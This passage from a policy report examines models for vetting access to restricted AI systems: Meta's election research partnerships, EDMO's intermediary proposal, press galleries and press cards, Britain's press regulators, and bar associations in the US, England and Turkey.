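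The press hardly noticed the clearest case of Meta's control. Some of the academics wanted to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarization, but Meta would not let them, possibly because it considered this impractical. Outsiders could therefore compare only the versions of Facebook that the company was willing to offer, and could not find out whether a better one was possible.

The academics answered doubts about their independence by pointing to the agreed terms and to their final say over the text. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) also credited them with "full operational and intellectual independence". This is consistent with Wagner's objection. He accepted that the academics controlled the papers, but said they could do so only because Meta had allowed it, and only with the data that Meta provided.

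The academics also could not control what Meta said about their work. Nick Clegg, the company's president of global affairs, wrote that the papers added to evidence that key features of its platforms did not "alone" cause harmful polarization. Wagner replied that hardly any serious scholar had said they did. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, some of the academics and the journal Science also objected to Clegg's account, and Science stood by its presentation when Meta asked it to add a question mark to its headline "Wired to Split". Stroud and Tucker did persuade Meta not to publish Clegg's statement before the papers.

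### The dispute over timing

A more serious problem emerged in 2024. Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election to calm the platform. The best-known experiment compared the chronological feed with the ordinary one. If the emergency changes had temporarily removed inflammatory posts from the ordinary feed, the comparison would have made Facebook's usual algorithm look less harmful than it was.

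Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports that Science published a letter making this criticism and an editorial acknowledging that the measures might have swayed the results. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research*, report that the study's researchers also accepted that the changes could have affected their findings. Meta had a good reason to calm its platform during a disputed election, and it need not have meant to spoil an experiment. Pre-registration and control over the writing did not protect the study, because the academics did not run the platform they were studying.

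*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) raises a statistical objection. In one of the joint studies, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.015) until the team corrected for the number of outcomes it had examined, which raised the p-value to 0.076, above the conventional limit of 0.05. Meta's researchers had accepted anything below 0.1 in an earlier paper about Facebook's benefits for well-being. This is a double standard, but the earlier paper seems to be at fault, because correcting for many outcomes is good practice and the academics had the final say on methods.

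The papers also came out slowly. Wagner said 17 were planned, and Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* listed six that had appeared by December 2024, after the 2024 presidential election.

### Delay, degraded data and the end of supply

Selection of recipients was the strongest part of Social Science One. Reviewers judged the proposals, Facebook stayed out of the decisions, and foundations provided the funding so that researchers took no money from the company. But the commission held no data, so every approved project still depended on Facebook to supply it. Facebook could deliver the data late, as it did until 2020, or supply worse data than it had promised, whether out of caution or by mistake.

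Facebook could also end researchers' access. While scholars waited for the main dataset, Social Science One had arranged for more than 80 of them to use CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for following public posts. Meta shut CrowdTangle in 2024, during the US election campaign, and offered a replacement with stricter, more limited access, according to Tech Policy Press' *There Is More Online Election Discourse Than Ever But Researchers See Less*.

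An AI developer would have the same choices. It could accept a panel's decision to admit a newsroom and still undermine it by providing an outdated model, allowing too few requests for a proper test, or delaying the contract until the story was no longer worth publishing. A statutory duty to supply access, like the one in Article 40, gives someone the power to object to such treatment.

### The European proposal

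The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, tried to design an intermediary that would serve many companies. Rebekah Tromble, who had signed the protest of December 2019 and later joined the Meta election study, chaired its first working group. In 2022 the group published a draft code of conduct for sharing data under EU privacy law. The code required vetting of researchers and their plans, and the group's members agreed unanimously that the platforms should not do it.

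A second group of sixteen people from platforms, universities and civil society began work on the new body in May 2023. EDMO's *Core Tasks and Principles for an Independent Intermediary Body* (2023) gave it six tasks and explicitly included data from generative AI companies. Several of the tasks correspond to things that went wrong at Facebook:

| Planned task | What it might have changed at Facebook |
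|---|---|
| Vet researchers and review their plans, and accredit universities to do the same | Little, since Social Science One already did this independently |
| Review platforms' descriptions of their data, and audit the data | Could have caught the missing American users earlier |
| Ask researchers which data they need most | Would have given more scholars a say in what Facebook prepared first |
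| Mediate disputes and hear researchers' appeals | Could have examined the refusal of network data |
| Run the privacy code and monitor compliance | Might have settled some of the legal doubts behind the delay |
| Advise regulators on applications | Nothing, because no regulator was involved |

EDMO wanted the accreditation of universities to prevent any single institution, including the new body, from becoming a bottleneck. Researchers without a university ethics board could use the central service instead.

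The plan was much vaguer about governance and funding. Trustees would represent the public instead of a region or interest group, and the bylaws would provide for independent review and sanctions. Funding arrangements would prevent "contributors or clients" from controlling the body, but EDMO did not name a funder or a budget. It promised recommendations on governance and funding in a final report, which does not appear to have followed. In August 2026, EDMO's *Access to Data* page still described the body as something to be created.

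Even a well-funded intermediary could not have compelled anyone. Under voluntary agreements, it could have certified to a platform that a researcher was qualified, but it would have depended on the platform to provide the data. It could only have advised under the Digital Services Act, because the national regulator makes the decision. Its data audits would have been useful in either case, and no one has taken on that work permanently.

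### The case for voluntary cooperation

When the election study began, neither American nor European law could have made Meta take part. Wagner thought that the academics could not have written their papers without its cooperation. They changed the feeds of consenting users and surveyed the same people repeatedly, adding another round of questions after the attack on the US Capitol. It is not clear that Article 40 could have replaced Meta's cooperation, since it obliges platforms to provide data, not to run experiments on their users. Approvals under it have also been slow. Casas, Dagher and O'Loughlin warn in *How do we get platforms to share data with independent researchers?* (2025) that companies have strong reasons to comply only partially even when everyone has agreed on the rules.

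This defence justifies doing the research, but it is weaker as a case for relying on such partnerships to hold a company to account. King and Persily, who had strong reason to defend the voluntary model, asked regulators in February 2020 to require platforms to share privacy-protected data. The election study also took years of its members' time, and few scholars outside rich universities could have afforded to refuse Meta's money and pay for their own assistants and press officers.

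Levi and Rajala (2020), in *Alternatives to Social Science One*, thought the two-group design was reasonable for highly sensitive data about individuals but doubted that every kind of data needed it. Heiss and Freiling would limit collaboration with platforms to subjects where the company has no conflict of interest. If academics had followed that advice in 2020, only Meta's own researchers could have run the election experiments, and the company would have decided whether to publish the results.

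## Selection by the press: correspondents' committees, press cards and press councils

Facebook's academic partners could vet other academics because scholars routinely review each other's proposals. Reporters don't, and few would show a planned investigation to a rival. But if a newsroom applied for access to a restricted AI model, someone would have to check that it wasn't an impostor with a convincing website, and other journalists are probably the best people to do that.

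Most press councils judge published articles and do not certify the people who wrote them. A typical council adopts a code of conduct, hears complaints from people who think a publication has broken it, and publishes its rulings. The nearest working models of vetting by the press are the committees of correspondents that run the press galleries of the US Congress and the associations that issue Germany's national press card. Britain has a less direct design, in which a public panel judges press regulators.

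### The congressional press galleries

Reporters who cover Congress decide which other reporters may use its press galleries, which include reserved seats above the two chambers and workrooms nearby. The system took shape in the late nineteenth century, partly to keep out lobbyists who posed as journalists. Daily newspapers, magazines and broadcasters have separate galleries, each with its own committee.

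Five correspondents run the daily gallery. Any active member may vote and stand for election, according to the House Press Gallery's *Standing Committee of Correspondents*. In 2025 the five came from the Washington Post, Axios, CQ Roll Call, the Spokesman-Review of Spokane and the Connecticut Mirror, a nonprofit news site, so the biggest newspapers did not control the gallery.

Politicians in Congress can overrule the correspondents, but they do not normally handle applications. The rules of the Senate Daily Press Gallery place applications under the "direction and control of the Speaker" of the House. The correspondents interpret the rules, subject to review by the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration. Congress also employs the galleries' staff.

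The criteria concern the applicant's job:

- The daily gallery admits "bona fide correspondents of repute" who work for recognized news organizations, live in the Washington area and need to be in the building.
- The Senate Radio-Television Gallery requires that news reporting take up most of the applicant's attention or supply more than half of the applicant's earned income.
- The Senate Periodical Press Gallery's *Gallery Rules* ask for two issues of the magazine and a letter in which an editor or other superior certifies that the applicant qualifies.
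- The daily gallery and the broadcasters' gallery forbid lobbying. The daily gallery also forbids publicity work and pressing claims before Congress or a federal department.

A reporter can meet all these requirements without revealing a story, which is an advantage over the developers' programs and Article 40. The galleries can require less of applicants because a seat in the Senate press gallery doesn't give anyone the means to attack a power grid, as privileged AI access might.

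### Consumers Union and the limits of review

In the early 1970s the magazine gallery turned down Consumer Reports, which tested products for a large readership and took no advertising. The gallery's rules required magazines to be independent of any industry, business, association or institution. The committee decided that Consumer Reports did not meet this requirement because its nonprofit owner and publisher, Consumers Union, also argued for consumers' interests before government bodies.

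Consumers Union sued the correspondents' association and the House and Senate officers who enforced its decisions. In *Consumers Union of U. S., Inc. v. Periodical Corresp. Ass'n*, the trial judge, Gesell (1973), ruled for Consumers Union, concluding that established correspondents were using unnecessary rules to shut out publications whose ownership or ideas they disliked.

In 1975 the federal appeals court in Washington reversed that judgment. The Constitution lets each house of Congress make its own rules, and the Speech or Debate Clause shields lawmakers from lawsuits over their legislative work. The correspondents were carrying out a task Congress had given them, so the court held that the same protection covered their decisions. Judges would therefore not decide whether Consumers Union deserved a seat, though it could still complain to Congress.

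The committee may have had good reason, since an organization that lobbies Congress could use a reporter's seat for lobbying. But a trade magazine that depends on an industry's advertising can also have an interest in legislation, and the rules treated that dependence as ordinary business. The gallery now accepts some nonprofit magazines, but not if the publisher lobbies. A similar rule for AI access would exclude many civil-society organizations that publish investigations and campaign for new laws.

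An earlier case in the daily gallery shows how a neutral-sounding rule can exclude a whole group. The gallery admitted only correspondents of daily newspapers, and most Black newspapers were weeklies. In 1947 the correspondents refused Louis Lautier, who wrote for the Atlanta Daily World as well as for Black weeklies. The elected politicians on the Senate Rules Committee corrected this wrongful refusal by overruling the correspondents, and Lautier became the gallery's first Black member.

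A 2014 case is harder to judge. The committee refused to accredit SCOTUSblog, a website that many lawyers and reporters relied on for news of the Supreme Court, because its publisher also argued cases before that court. The conflict of interest was real, but small specialist sites often depend on people who have another job in the field, and a committee drawn from conventional newsrooms may be more suspicious of such ties than of a newspaper's ties to its advertisers.

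### When the government takes over the gate

The White House and the Pentagon have changed their press rules repeatedly since 2025. The White House Correspondents' Association, a private group of reporters, used to choose the daily pool, the small group that follows the president into places too small for all the reporters. Baptist News Global dates that tradition back 111 years. In February 2025 the administration began choosing the pool itself, and the association had no law or contract it could use to stop the change.

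By then the White House had barred the Associated Press from the pool because it kept writing "Gulf of Mexico" after Trump renamed it the Gulf of America. After the agency won in a trial court that April, the administration ended the wire services' permanent place in the pool, according to Reuters, which also lost its place. In June an appeals court allowed the exclusion to continue. According to The Desk (2025), the judges distinguished the general credentials that more than 1,000 journalists hold from the pool, which includes about one percent of them and which nobody has an absolute right to join. The Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, argued that the government may not exclude news organizations from the pool for their views, and that other members would become more cautious if it could.

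Courts have protected ordinary credentials better. On September 18, 2026, Trump announced that CNN, MS NOW and Politico would lose access to the White House, a ban that covered more than 70 journalists. The three outlets sued on September 21, and Judge Timothy Kelly temporarily restored their passes on September 24, according to Gavel Grab's *Judge Blocks Trump’s Ban on CNN, MS NOW and Politico Reporters* (2026). On October 13, Kelly extended that protection until the lawsuit ends. He concluded from Trump's public statements that the president wanted more favorable coverage and was not acting on a security concern, according to NPR's *CNN, MS NOW and Politico prevail against White House — for now* (2026). The administration appealed on October 14, as Katz reports in *Trump Admin Appeals Ruling Blocking CNN, MS NOW and Politico White House* (2026).

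ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox News, which supply the television pool, also put pressure on the White House by agreeing to boycott coverage of Trump in support of the three outlets, according to *Judge Blocks Trump's White House Press Ban, Orders Credentials Restored for CNN* (2026), a summary of reporting by Poynter. Reporters can bargain this way because a president wants to be on television. An AI developer would have little reason to care if several newspapers stopped testing its model in protest, and might welcome the reduced scrutiny.

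At the Pentagon, journalists' collective refusal of new press rules left the government to decide who got access. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department adopted a policy that let officials withdraw a press pass for lawful reporting, including asking sources questions. Nearly the whole press corps handed in its badges rather than sign. The corps shrank to 26 journalists, and in November the department accredited 60 more, mostly from pro-Trump outlets, DW reported. The Pentagon could still say it had a press corps, and an AI panel that admitted only the developer's friends would pose the same danger.

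The New York Times sued, and on March 20, 2026, Judge Paul Friedman struck down the provisions it had challenged and ordered the Pentagon to restore the credentials of seven Times journalists, according to *Federal judge* (2026) by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP). RCFP had supported the newspaper in court. Friedman found that the policy was meant to weed out disfavored journalists.

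One business day later, the Pentagon issued a new policy that closed the reporters' workspace and required an escort for every credentialed journalist in the building, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *New York Times v. Department of Defense*. Friedman ruled in April that this policy defied his order, but appeals judges let the escort rule stand for the time being. They did so again on July 16, in a second lawsuit, and agreed to hear the appeal quickly (Singh, 2026, *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon’s escort policy for journalists*). The Times had won back its passes, but they were less useful than before. Escorts may well improve security, but sources are unlikely to speak frankly in front of them.

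A president who dislikes a reporter cannot remove that reporter from the congressional galleries, because the executive branch does not run them. But mistakes by the correspondents who control admission are harder to correct. CNN could ask a judge to review an official's reasons for excluding it, but Consumers Union could not get the same review of its peers' decision. Journalists who decided who gets privileged AI access would presumably lack Congress's immunity. However, a newsroom excluded by a private developer could not use CNN's main argument, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not companies.

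### Germany's press card

German press associations issue a card that police and other authorities accept as evidence that its holder is a journalist. A standing commission decides which associations may issue the card, and those associations decide which journalists receive it. The German press council (Deutscher Presserat) names two of the commission's four members, and the conference of federal and state interior ministers names the other two.

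An association must meet criteria meant to ensure its reliability before it can issue press cards. It may not issue them commercially or as its main purpose, a rule aimed at businesses that would earn more by approving more people. Six associations qualified when the card returned in 2018 after an absence of about ten years: two for publishers, two unions for journalists, one for photographers and one for sports reporters. According to the Presserat, deciding case by case who worked professionally as a journalist took considerable effort while there was no card.

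The ministers do not vet individual reporters, although the chair of their conference signs the press card. According to Saxony's interior ministry, the card is valid for one calendar year, changes color annually and has several security features. Yearly renewal screens out people who have left journalism but would remain on a permanent list.

Only full-time journalists can get the card. The conditions of the Landesverband der Zeitungsverleger in Rheinland-Pfalz und Saarland (2023), a regional publishers' association, exclude people who only occasionally do responsible journalism in the public interest. Applicants do not have to join the association, which removes one easy way to favor members. A leaflet from another regional publishers' group, VSZV (2018), defines "full-time" as earning most of one's living from journalism.

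The income test does not depend on the medium. A freelancer or online reporter can pass it, but a teacher who runs a respected local blog in the evenings cannot. Neither can someone who earns a living as an engineer and writes about technical failures, though that person might be unusually good at testing an AI model. Kahl (2014) had already described disputes over bloggers and citizen journalists in *Verfassungskonforme Presseakkreditierung*, before the current card existed.

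Being refused a card does less harm than it might, because German law does not require one to practice journalism, whereas lawyers need a license. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2020), the German parliament's research service, describes the card as a simplified form of proof. Journalists without one can show other evidence, such as published articles or a letter from an editor, and at least one company issues its own cards, mostly to part-time specialist journalists. An AI gatekeeper could copy this arrangement by approving cardholders quickly and reviewing everyone else individually, which would take longer. If it accepted only the card, the full-time rule would become a barrier its German designers did not intend.

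The card is valuable enough that people forge it. The Deutscher Presserat's *Bundeseinheitlicher Presseausweis* (2020) reported that four people with fake cards had signed undertakings to stop using them. The council was suing a fifth, who had tried to get into a trade fair. An AI developer could reduce the risk of forgery by checking each card with the association that issued it. But a valid card would show only that the holder was a journalist, who could still pass the login to somebody else.

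### Britain's regulator of regulators

The German commission approves associations, and Britain applied a similar idea to press regulation. In 2011 the public learned that people working for the News of the World had hacked the phone of a murdered schoolgirl, and the government set up an inquiry under the judge Brian Leveson. In November 2012 Leveson reported that the existing complaints body was too close to the publishers who paid for it. He wanted the press to create a new regulator, independent of publishers and politicians, and wanted another body to check that it stayed independent.

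A royal charter of October 2013 set up that second body, the Press Recognition Panel. Press regulators may apply to the panel for recognition, and it checks, among other things, whether each one has an independent board without serving editors, handles complaints fairly and offers inexpensive arbitration. The panel reviews recognized regulators again at set intervals, but it does not judge newspapers or their articles.

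The charter contains unusually detailed protections for the panel itself:

- The independent Commissioner for Public Appointments set up a committee to choose the first members. Editors, publishers, ministers and members of the House of Commons cannot serve.
- The state paid for the first three years, after which the panel was to charge fees to the regulators it recognized.
- Changing the charter requires a two-thirds majority of those voting in each house of Parliament.

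Most large publishers stayed outside anyway. They objected that party leaders had negotiated the charter and that Parliament could amend it, which in their view gave politicians some influence over press regulation. They also feared the cost of arbitration. In 2014 most national newspapers joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which is funded by publishers and has never sought recognition. The Guardian and the Financial Times joined neither system and kept their own complaints procedures.

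The objection about politicians was partly symbolic. Parliament can regulate the press by ordinary law with a simple majority, so a charter that takes a two-thirds majority to amend adds little to its power. However, a recognized system would have given a hostile government an institution to take over, which is easier than building one. Publishers also had an obvious interest in a regulator whose budget they controlled.

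Impress won recognition in October 2016 and is the only regulator to have done so. Most of its members are small or local publications. Its money came mainly from the family charity of Max Mosley, the former head of motor racing's governing body. Mosley had won a privacy case against the News of the World and campaigned for stricter rules on the press. Critics asked how newspapers could trust a regulator that depended on money from one of their best-known opponents.

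The charity gave its money to a separate trust, which had agreed to fund Impress for several years and had no say in its rulings. The panel accepted that this made Impress independent. The News Media Association, which represents publishers, challenged the decision in the High Court and lost in 2017. The judges accepted the arrangement, but it did little to change the minds of the publishers Impress needed to attract. An AI gatekeeper funded by a developer, or by a donor known for attacking developers, could face the same distrust even if nobody influenced its decisions.

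Parliament had planned to use legal costs to encourage publishers to join a recognized regulator. Under section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, a publisher outside one would usually have had to pay both sides' legal costs, even if it won the case. Members would have had protection against paying a claimant's costs. Supporters thought this would give ordinary people affordable justice. Newspapers replied that anyone with a weak claim could threaten them with ruinous bills for accurate reporting. No government brought the section into force, and Parliament repealed it in the Media Act 2024. The law still offers a lesser incentive by protecting members of a recognized regulator from exemplary damages (extra damages meant to punish).

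The panel therefore did its job but had almost nobody to supervise. For AI, a similar panel could check whether a press association, a university network and an NGO federation each vetted applicants fairly, without learning what the applicants were investigating. Newsrooms would have a much better reason to take part than British publishers did, because they would gain access they wanted. The developer would be the reluctant party, and it could stay outside, as IPSO did, unless a law or contract obliged it to accept recognized gatekeepers' decisions.

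### What journalists could and could not vet for an AI developer

A press body could do the part of vetting that newsrooms least want to leave to a developer. It could confirm that a reporter exists, works for the stated publication and has an editor who takes responsibility for the request. The developer would receive a yes or no, and the editor's letter need not describe the story. Journalists can also recognize a genuine small publication that lacks the registration papers a company's automated check requires.

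Press bodies would be much worse at judging danger. The galleries' published criteria and the German card's conditions concern employment, income and conflicts of interest, not whether a newsroom can keep intruders out of its accounts. This is a serious gap because newsrooms hold secrets that spies want. A gatekeeper for less restricted models would need security conditions like those Anthropic sets for penetration testers. A technical body could check that newsrooms meet them without seeing reporters' questions. But someone would still have to monitor for misuse after approval, and a press association has neither the staff nor the access to read a developer's logs.

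The usefulness of a press body also depends on the kind of access. A press card is reasonable evidence for a journalist who wants to run more tests on the public version of a model without losing their account, since that takes little more than proof of identity and a sensible set of rules. It is far from enough for a model that can attack well-protected systems by itself, because the theft of an honest reporter's laptop could cause as much damage as an impostor.

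Scarcity would make the profession's bias worse. Admitting one more reporter to a crowded gallery has little effect on the existing members, and German associations can print as many press cards as they need. But a developer might offer only twenty places in an early test, and the correspondents who filled them would be deciding whether a competitor could find the same story first. Stigler would have expected them to set strict standards for newcomers. Drawing lots among qualified applicants would remove the temptation to exclude competitors, but would sometimes give a place to a newsroom that makes poor use of it.

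## Selection by a licensed profession: bar associations

Bars, the bodies that license or represent lawyers, could be useful for deciding whom to trust with a restricted AI model or its records, because a lawyer who loses the license to practice has to find another occupation. A German reporter, by contrast, can work without a press card. No AI program is known to use a bar in this way, so the evidence comes from bars' ordinary work and their conflicts with governments.

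### What a law license adds

The word "bar" covers two kinds of organization in the United States. A state's highest court usually controls who may practice law. Ohio's constitution, for example, gives the state supreme court power over admission and discipline (FTC, 2026), and the court appoints the state's board of bar examiners. The American Bar Association (ABA), in contrast, is a voluntary association of lawyers and cannot take away anyone's license. In Turkey and some other countries, one body both licenses lawyers and speaks for them.

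Licensing authorities have powers that press councils lack:

- They control entry, usually by requiring a law degree and an exam.
- They check character. In the United States, examiners look into applicants' criminal records, debts and past dishonesty, and can reject someone who conceals a conviction.
- They enforce duties. Lawyers must keep clients' information confidential, avoid conflicts of interest and refuse to help a client commit a crime.
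- They can reprimand a lawyer, suspend the license or end the lawyer's career.

Courts already rely on the threat of sanctions against lawyers to protect secrets. In a US lawsuit over software, a judge can let one side's lawyers read the other side's source code but forbid them to show it to their own client. A lawyer who leaks the code risks punishment for contempt of court and the loss of a license worth decades of income. A judge could use the same kind of order to give a litigant's lawyers the logs of a harmful chatbot conversation, and no new vetting body would be needed.

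Bar discipline comes after the damage and often takes years. It also does little to deter a lawyer who is about to retire, or one whom a foreign intelligence service pays well enough.

A license doesn't show that a lawyer can design a sound test of a model or keep intruders out of the firm's computers. It is also poor evidence of why the lawyer wants access, because lawyers work for clients, and the client might be a competitor hoping to copy the model. Explaining a request in detail, or letting the developer keep logs, could expose what the client said in confidence. A bar association also has no authority over most reporters, researchers and technical experts, because they are not lawyers.

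### Dentists who kept out their competitors

The main US rule on professions that control their own market comes from the Supreme Court's *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a case about teeth whitening. North Carolina's dental board had eight members. Dentists elected six from among themselves, hygienists elected one, and the governor appointed a consumer. No public official could remove an elected member.

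Dentists in the state, including most of the board's members, earned substantial fees from teeth whitening. Around 2003 other businesses began to offer it for less. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices, and few mentioned possible harm to customers, according to the opinion as published by FindLaw. A dentist ran the board's investigation, and neither the hygienist member nor the consumer member took part. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling the newcomers and their suppliers to stop, and often warned that practicing dentistry without a license was a crime. It also suggested that shopping malls consider expelling whitening kiosks. The newcomers stopped offering the service.

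State law did not say whether teeth whitening counted as dentistry. The board could have sued the newcomers or proposed a formal rule, but a judge or an independent state commission would have reviewed its position. When the FTC accused the board of unfair competition in 2010, the board replied that antitrust law did not apply to it because it was a state agency.

The Supreme Court rejected that defense by six votes to three. If people active in a market control a board that regulates it, the board is immune from antitrust law only when the state has clearly adopted a policy of limiting competition and actively supervises how the board carries it out. The supervisor must:

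- examine the substance of the board's decision;
- have the power to veto or change it;
- actually make a decision, since the mere possibility of a review is not enough;
- not be active in the same market.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that professional ethics and self-interest can blend in ways that even the professionals find hard to detect, and he did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. Still, the evidence would come close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's strict test for capture. The complaints were about price, the FTC found plenty of evidence that whitening was safe, and the board's chief operations officer spoke of "going forth to do battle" with the competition.

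In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that the board was a state agency and that this should have settled the matter. He also asked why the Court worried only about boards of practitioners, when interest groups can capture regulators in many other ways. This is a fair criticism of the rule as a general remedy for capture, because the rule would not affect a panel of civil servants who had no stake in the market but deferred to an AI developer on everything.

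The decision exposed unsupervised boards of practitioners to antitrust claims, but it did not forbid such boards or require states to supervise them. Antitrust claims concern harm to competition, so a small security firm might have one if its rivals kept it out of an access program. A newsroom that a panel rejected for asking awkward questions probably would not have one, unless it could show that the panel's members were protecting their own business.

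### Separating regulation from representation in England and Wales

Parliament chose a different remedy for lawyers in England and Wales. Until the 2000s, lawyers' professional bodies both regulated them and represented their interests. A UK government paper reported concerns that these bodies did not put consumers first, particularly when handling complaints, and that some of their rules restricted competition. In 2003 ministers asked David Clementi to review the system. The Legal Services Board's *History of the reforms* lists his main recommendations of December 2004: a new oversight regulator, a separate body for complaints, and the separation of regulation from representation within each professional body.

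The *Legal Services Act 2007* put this into law. Section 30 requires the oversight regulator, the Legal Services Board, to make rules ensuring that a professional body's representative work does not prejudice its regulatory work, and that the body takes regulatory decisions independently "so far as reasonably practicable". The Board made its first rules in December 2009. They bound both the Law Society, which represents solicitors, and its regulatory arm, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), according to the SRA's *Independent regulation*.

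Under the Act, a professional body needs the Board's approval for the annual fee that lawyers must pay to practice, and may spend the money only on permitted purposes. Most of the Board's members must be non-lawyers. The Board can direct, censure or fine a professional body and, as a last resort, recommend that the government remove the body's powers.

The Board has had to enforce the separation. In 2013 it found that the Bar Council, which represents barristers, had improperly influenced its own regulatory arm over the rule on when barristers must accept a client. The Act did not end the profession's influence, but an outsider had the power to investigate it. In the North Carolina case, by contrast, a federal agency litigated for about five years to establish that the dental board needed supervision.

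One weakness is that a government minister, the Lord Chancellor, appoints the Legal Services Board, which gives the government an indirect way to influence the profession. Publishers had a similar fear that Parliament might use the royal charter to influence press regulators. If a bar vetted applicants for an AI developer, its regulatory arm should still be the part that does it.

### Rival bars and a dismissed board in Turkey

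Turkey's large city bars have often criticized the government. In July 2020 parliament ended their local monopolies by allowing a group of at least 2,000 lawyers to found a second bar in any province with more than 5,000. Only Istanbul, Ankara and Izmir had that many lawyers. The law also reduced the big cities' weight in the national union of bars by giving each bar one extra delegate for every 5,000 members instead of every 300.

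The government presented the change as a move toward pluralism. Most of the existing bars opposed it, arguing that lawyers would sort themselves by politics and that judges could then guess a lawyer's loyalties from their bar. A choice of gatekeepers can protect applicants if one gatekeeper treats them unfairly. But the change offered that choice only in the three biggest cities, and the new voting rule strengthened the smaller bars at the expense of those cities' bars, so the government's explanation is hard to accept in full.

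Lawyers in Istanbul founded a second bar, but the original remained far larger. It had about 65,000 members in October 2024, when İbrahim Kaboğlu, a professor of constitutional law, won its presidency against a group that had led the bar for years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Academic Kaboğlu becomes new head of Istanbul Bar Association*. About 35,000 lawyers voted, but there were so many candidates that Kaboğlu needed only about 7,200 votes to win.

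Two months later the new board issued a statement about the killing of two Kurdish journalists in Syria. Prosecutors charged the board's members with spreading terrorist propaganda, and a separate civil case sought their removal. On March 21, 2025, the civil court dismissed Kaboğlu and the whole elected board for acting outside the bar's mandate, according to the Law Society's *Protect lawyers’ freedom, protect justice in Turkey*. Kaboğlu had argued in court that a bar's leaders answer to its general assembly, which in February had reviewed the board's first four months and cleared the board (Bianet's *Court removes Istanbul Bar board over statement on killed Kurdish journalists*).

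It is reasonable to limit what a compulsory professional body may say in its members' names, since members cannot easily leave. But the court could have ruled on the statement without removing everyone who had approved it. According to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *İstanbul Bar president, board members acquitted in terrorism propaganda case*, the national union of bars called the decision unconstitutional and politically motivated.

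On January 9, 2026, the criminal court acquitted all 11 defendants, and the prosecutor said the acquittals would be appealed (Lawyers' Rights Watch Canada, *Turkey*, 2026). The board had been dismissed even though the bar's members had elected it, but at that point it was still in office because the dismissal was under appeal.

A new treaty could make such interference harder. In May 2025 the Council of Europe, whose 46 member states include Turkey, opened a convention on the protection of lawyers for signature (Council of Europe, 2025). States that join must let professional associations operate as independent, self-governing bodies. They also take on obligations concerning lawyers' professional rights, their freedom of expression and disciplinary proceedings against them (eucrim, *CoE Convention on Protection of Lawyers Opened for Signature*). A group of experts will monitor compliance.

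The convention is not yet binding. More than 20 states had signed it by June 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Convention for the Protection of the Profession of Lawyer*, but it needs eight ratifications, including six from Council of Europe members. At the end of October only Albania and Bosnia and Herzegovina had ratified it, according to the Ukrainian National Bar Association's *Council of Europe Convention for the Protection of the Profession of Lawyer*. A government that wants to control its lawyers can also decline to join.

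### The American Bar Association and federal judges

The American Bar Association has sent the Senate evaluations of nominees for federal judgeships, which are lifetime appointments, since 1948. Its president, Bay (2025), described the method in a letter to the Justice Department. A standing committee of volunteer lawyers reads each nominee's legal writing, holds at least 40 confidential interviews with judges, lawyers and others who know the nominee, and then questions the nominee about anything adverse. It considers integrity, competence and temperament, and expects at least 12 years of legal practice. The members vote to rate the nominee Well Qualified, Qualified or Not Qualified. The U.S. president and the Senate are free to ignore the rating.

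The committee doesn't share its information with the association's leaders, who take public positions on political questions, or show them its ratings in advance. This is a version of the English separation, but the association set it up itself and no outside regulator enforces it.

The committee's influence depended on when it saw the candidates' names. Under Ronald Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Barack Obama, it rated candidates for the lower courts before the president nominated them, so the White House could quietly drop someone with a bad rating. George W. Bush and Trump did not let it rate candidates before nomination. Joe Biden didn't either, but he said that this was to save time and that he valued the ratings, according to WFIN's *American Bar Association blasts Bondi’s decision to block it from judicial nominations*.

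In March, Republican members of the U.S. Senate (2025) wrote to Bay that the association was "biased and ideologically captured", and urged Trump to remove it from the process entirely. They were reacting to its statements criticizing the administration. On May 29 Attorney General Pam Bondi ended the Justice Department's cooperation. TIME's *Pam Bondi Curtails American Bar Association’s Role in Vetting Trump’s Judicial Nominees* reports that Bondi called the association an "activist" group and cut off its access to non-public information about nominees. Nominees were no longer to answer the committee's questions, give it interviews or sign waivers opening their disciplinary records.

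Bondi's main reasons were that the ratings "invariably and demonstrably" favored Democratic presidents' nominees and that no private group deserved "special access", a phrase Fox News quoted from the letter. Bondi complained that some administrations had even let a rating decide whether they nominated someone.

Bay replied on June 10 that over the previous two decades, including Trump's first term, the committee had rated at least 96.9% of each administration's nominees Qualified or better. It had given all three of Trump's Supreme Court nominees the top rating. Of the ten nominees it found Not Qualified in that term, five had fallen short on professional competence because they lacked trial or litigation experience. Bay also pointed out that Bondi had not named any nominee who objected to the interviews.

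These figures refute "invariably" but don't rule out bias. They combine the two passing grades, so they can't show whether Democratic nominees got the higher one more often. An experience requirement can also disadvantage a president who prefers younger judges, even if the committee applies it evenly. The quoted parts of Bondi's letter offer no better evidence of deliberate favoritism. The department answered Bay by repeating that the association no longer treated all nominees fairly.

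The department could end the cooperation without resolving the dispute over bias, because no statute obliged it to send the committee anything. One letter stopped an arrangement that Bay said went back 72 years. The committee can still rate nominees from public records and interviews with people willing to talk, but it has lost the sealed disciplinary files and the nominees' own answers, which an ordinary reader of the public record could not obtain.

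### States look for other law-school accreditors

The association also helps decide who can become a lawyer. A council within it accredits law schools, and many states let only graduates of those schools take the bar exam. The federal government has recognized the council as the accreditor for the basic US law degree since 1952 and still recognizes no other.

During 2026 several states stopped relying on it alone:

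| State | What changed |
|---|---|
| Texas, January | The state supreme court now approves law schools itself |
| Florida, January | The state supreme court may approve schools that other federally recognized accreditors have accredited |
| Alabama, April | From January 2027, graduates of all five law schools in the state can take the exam, including two schools without ABA accreditation |
| Tennessee, October | The state supreme court will keep a list of approved accreditors, with the ABA council still on it |

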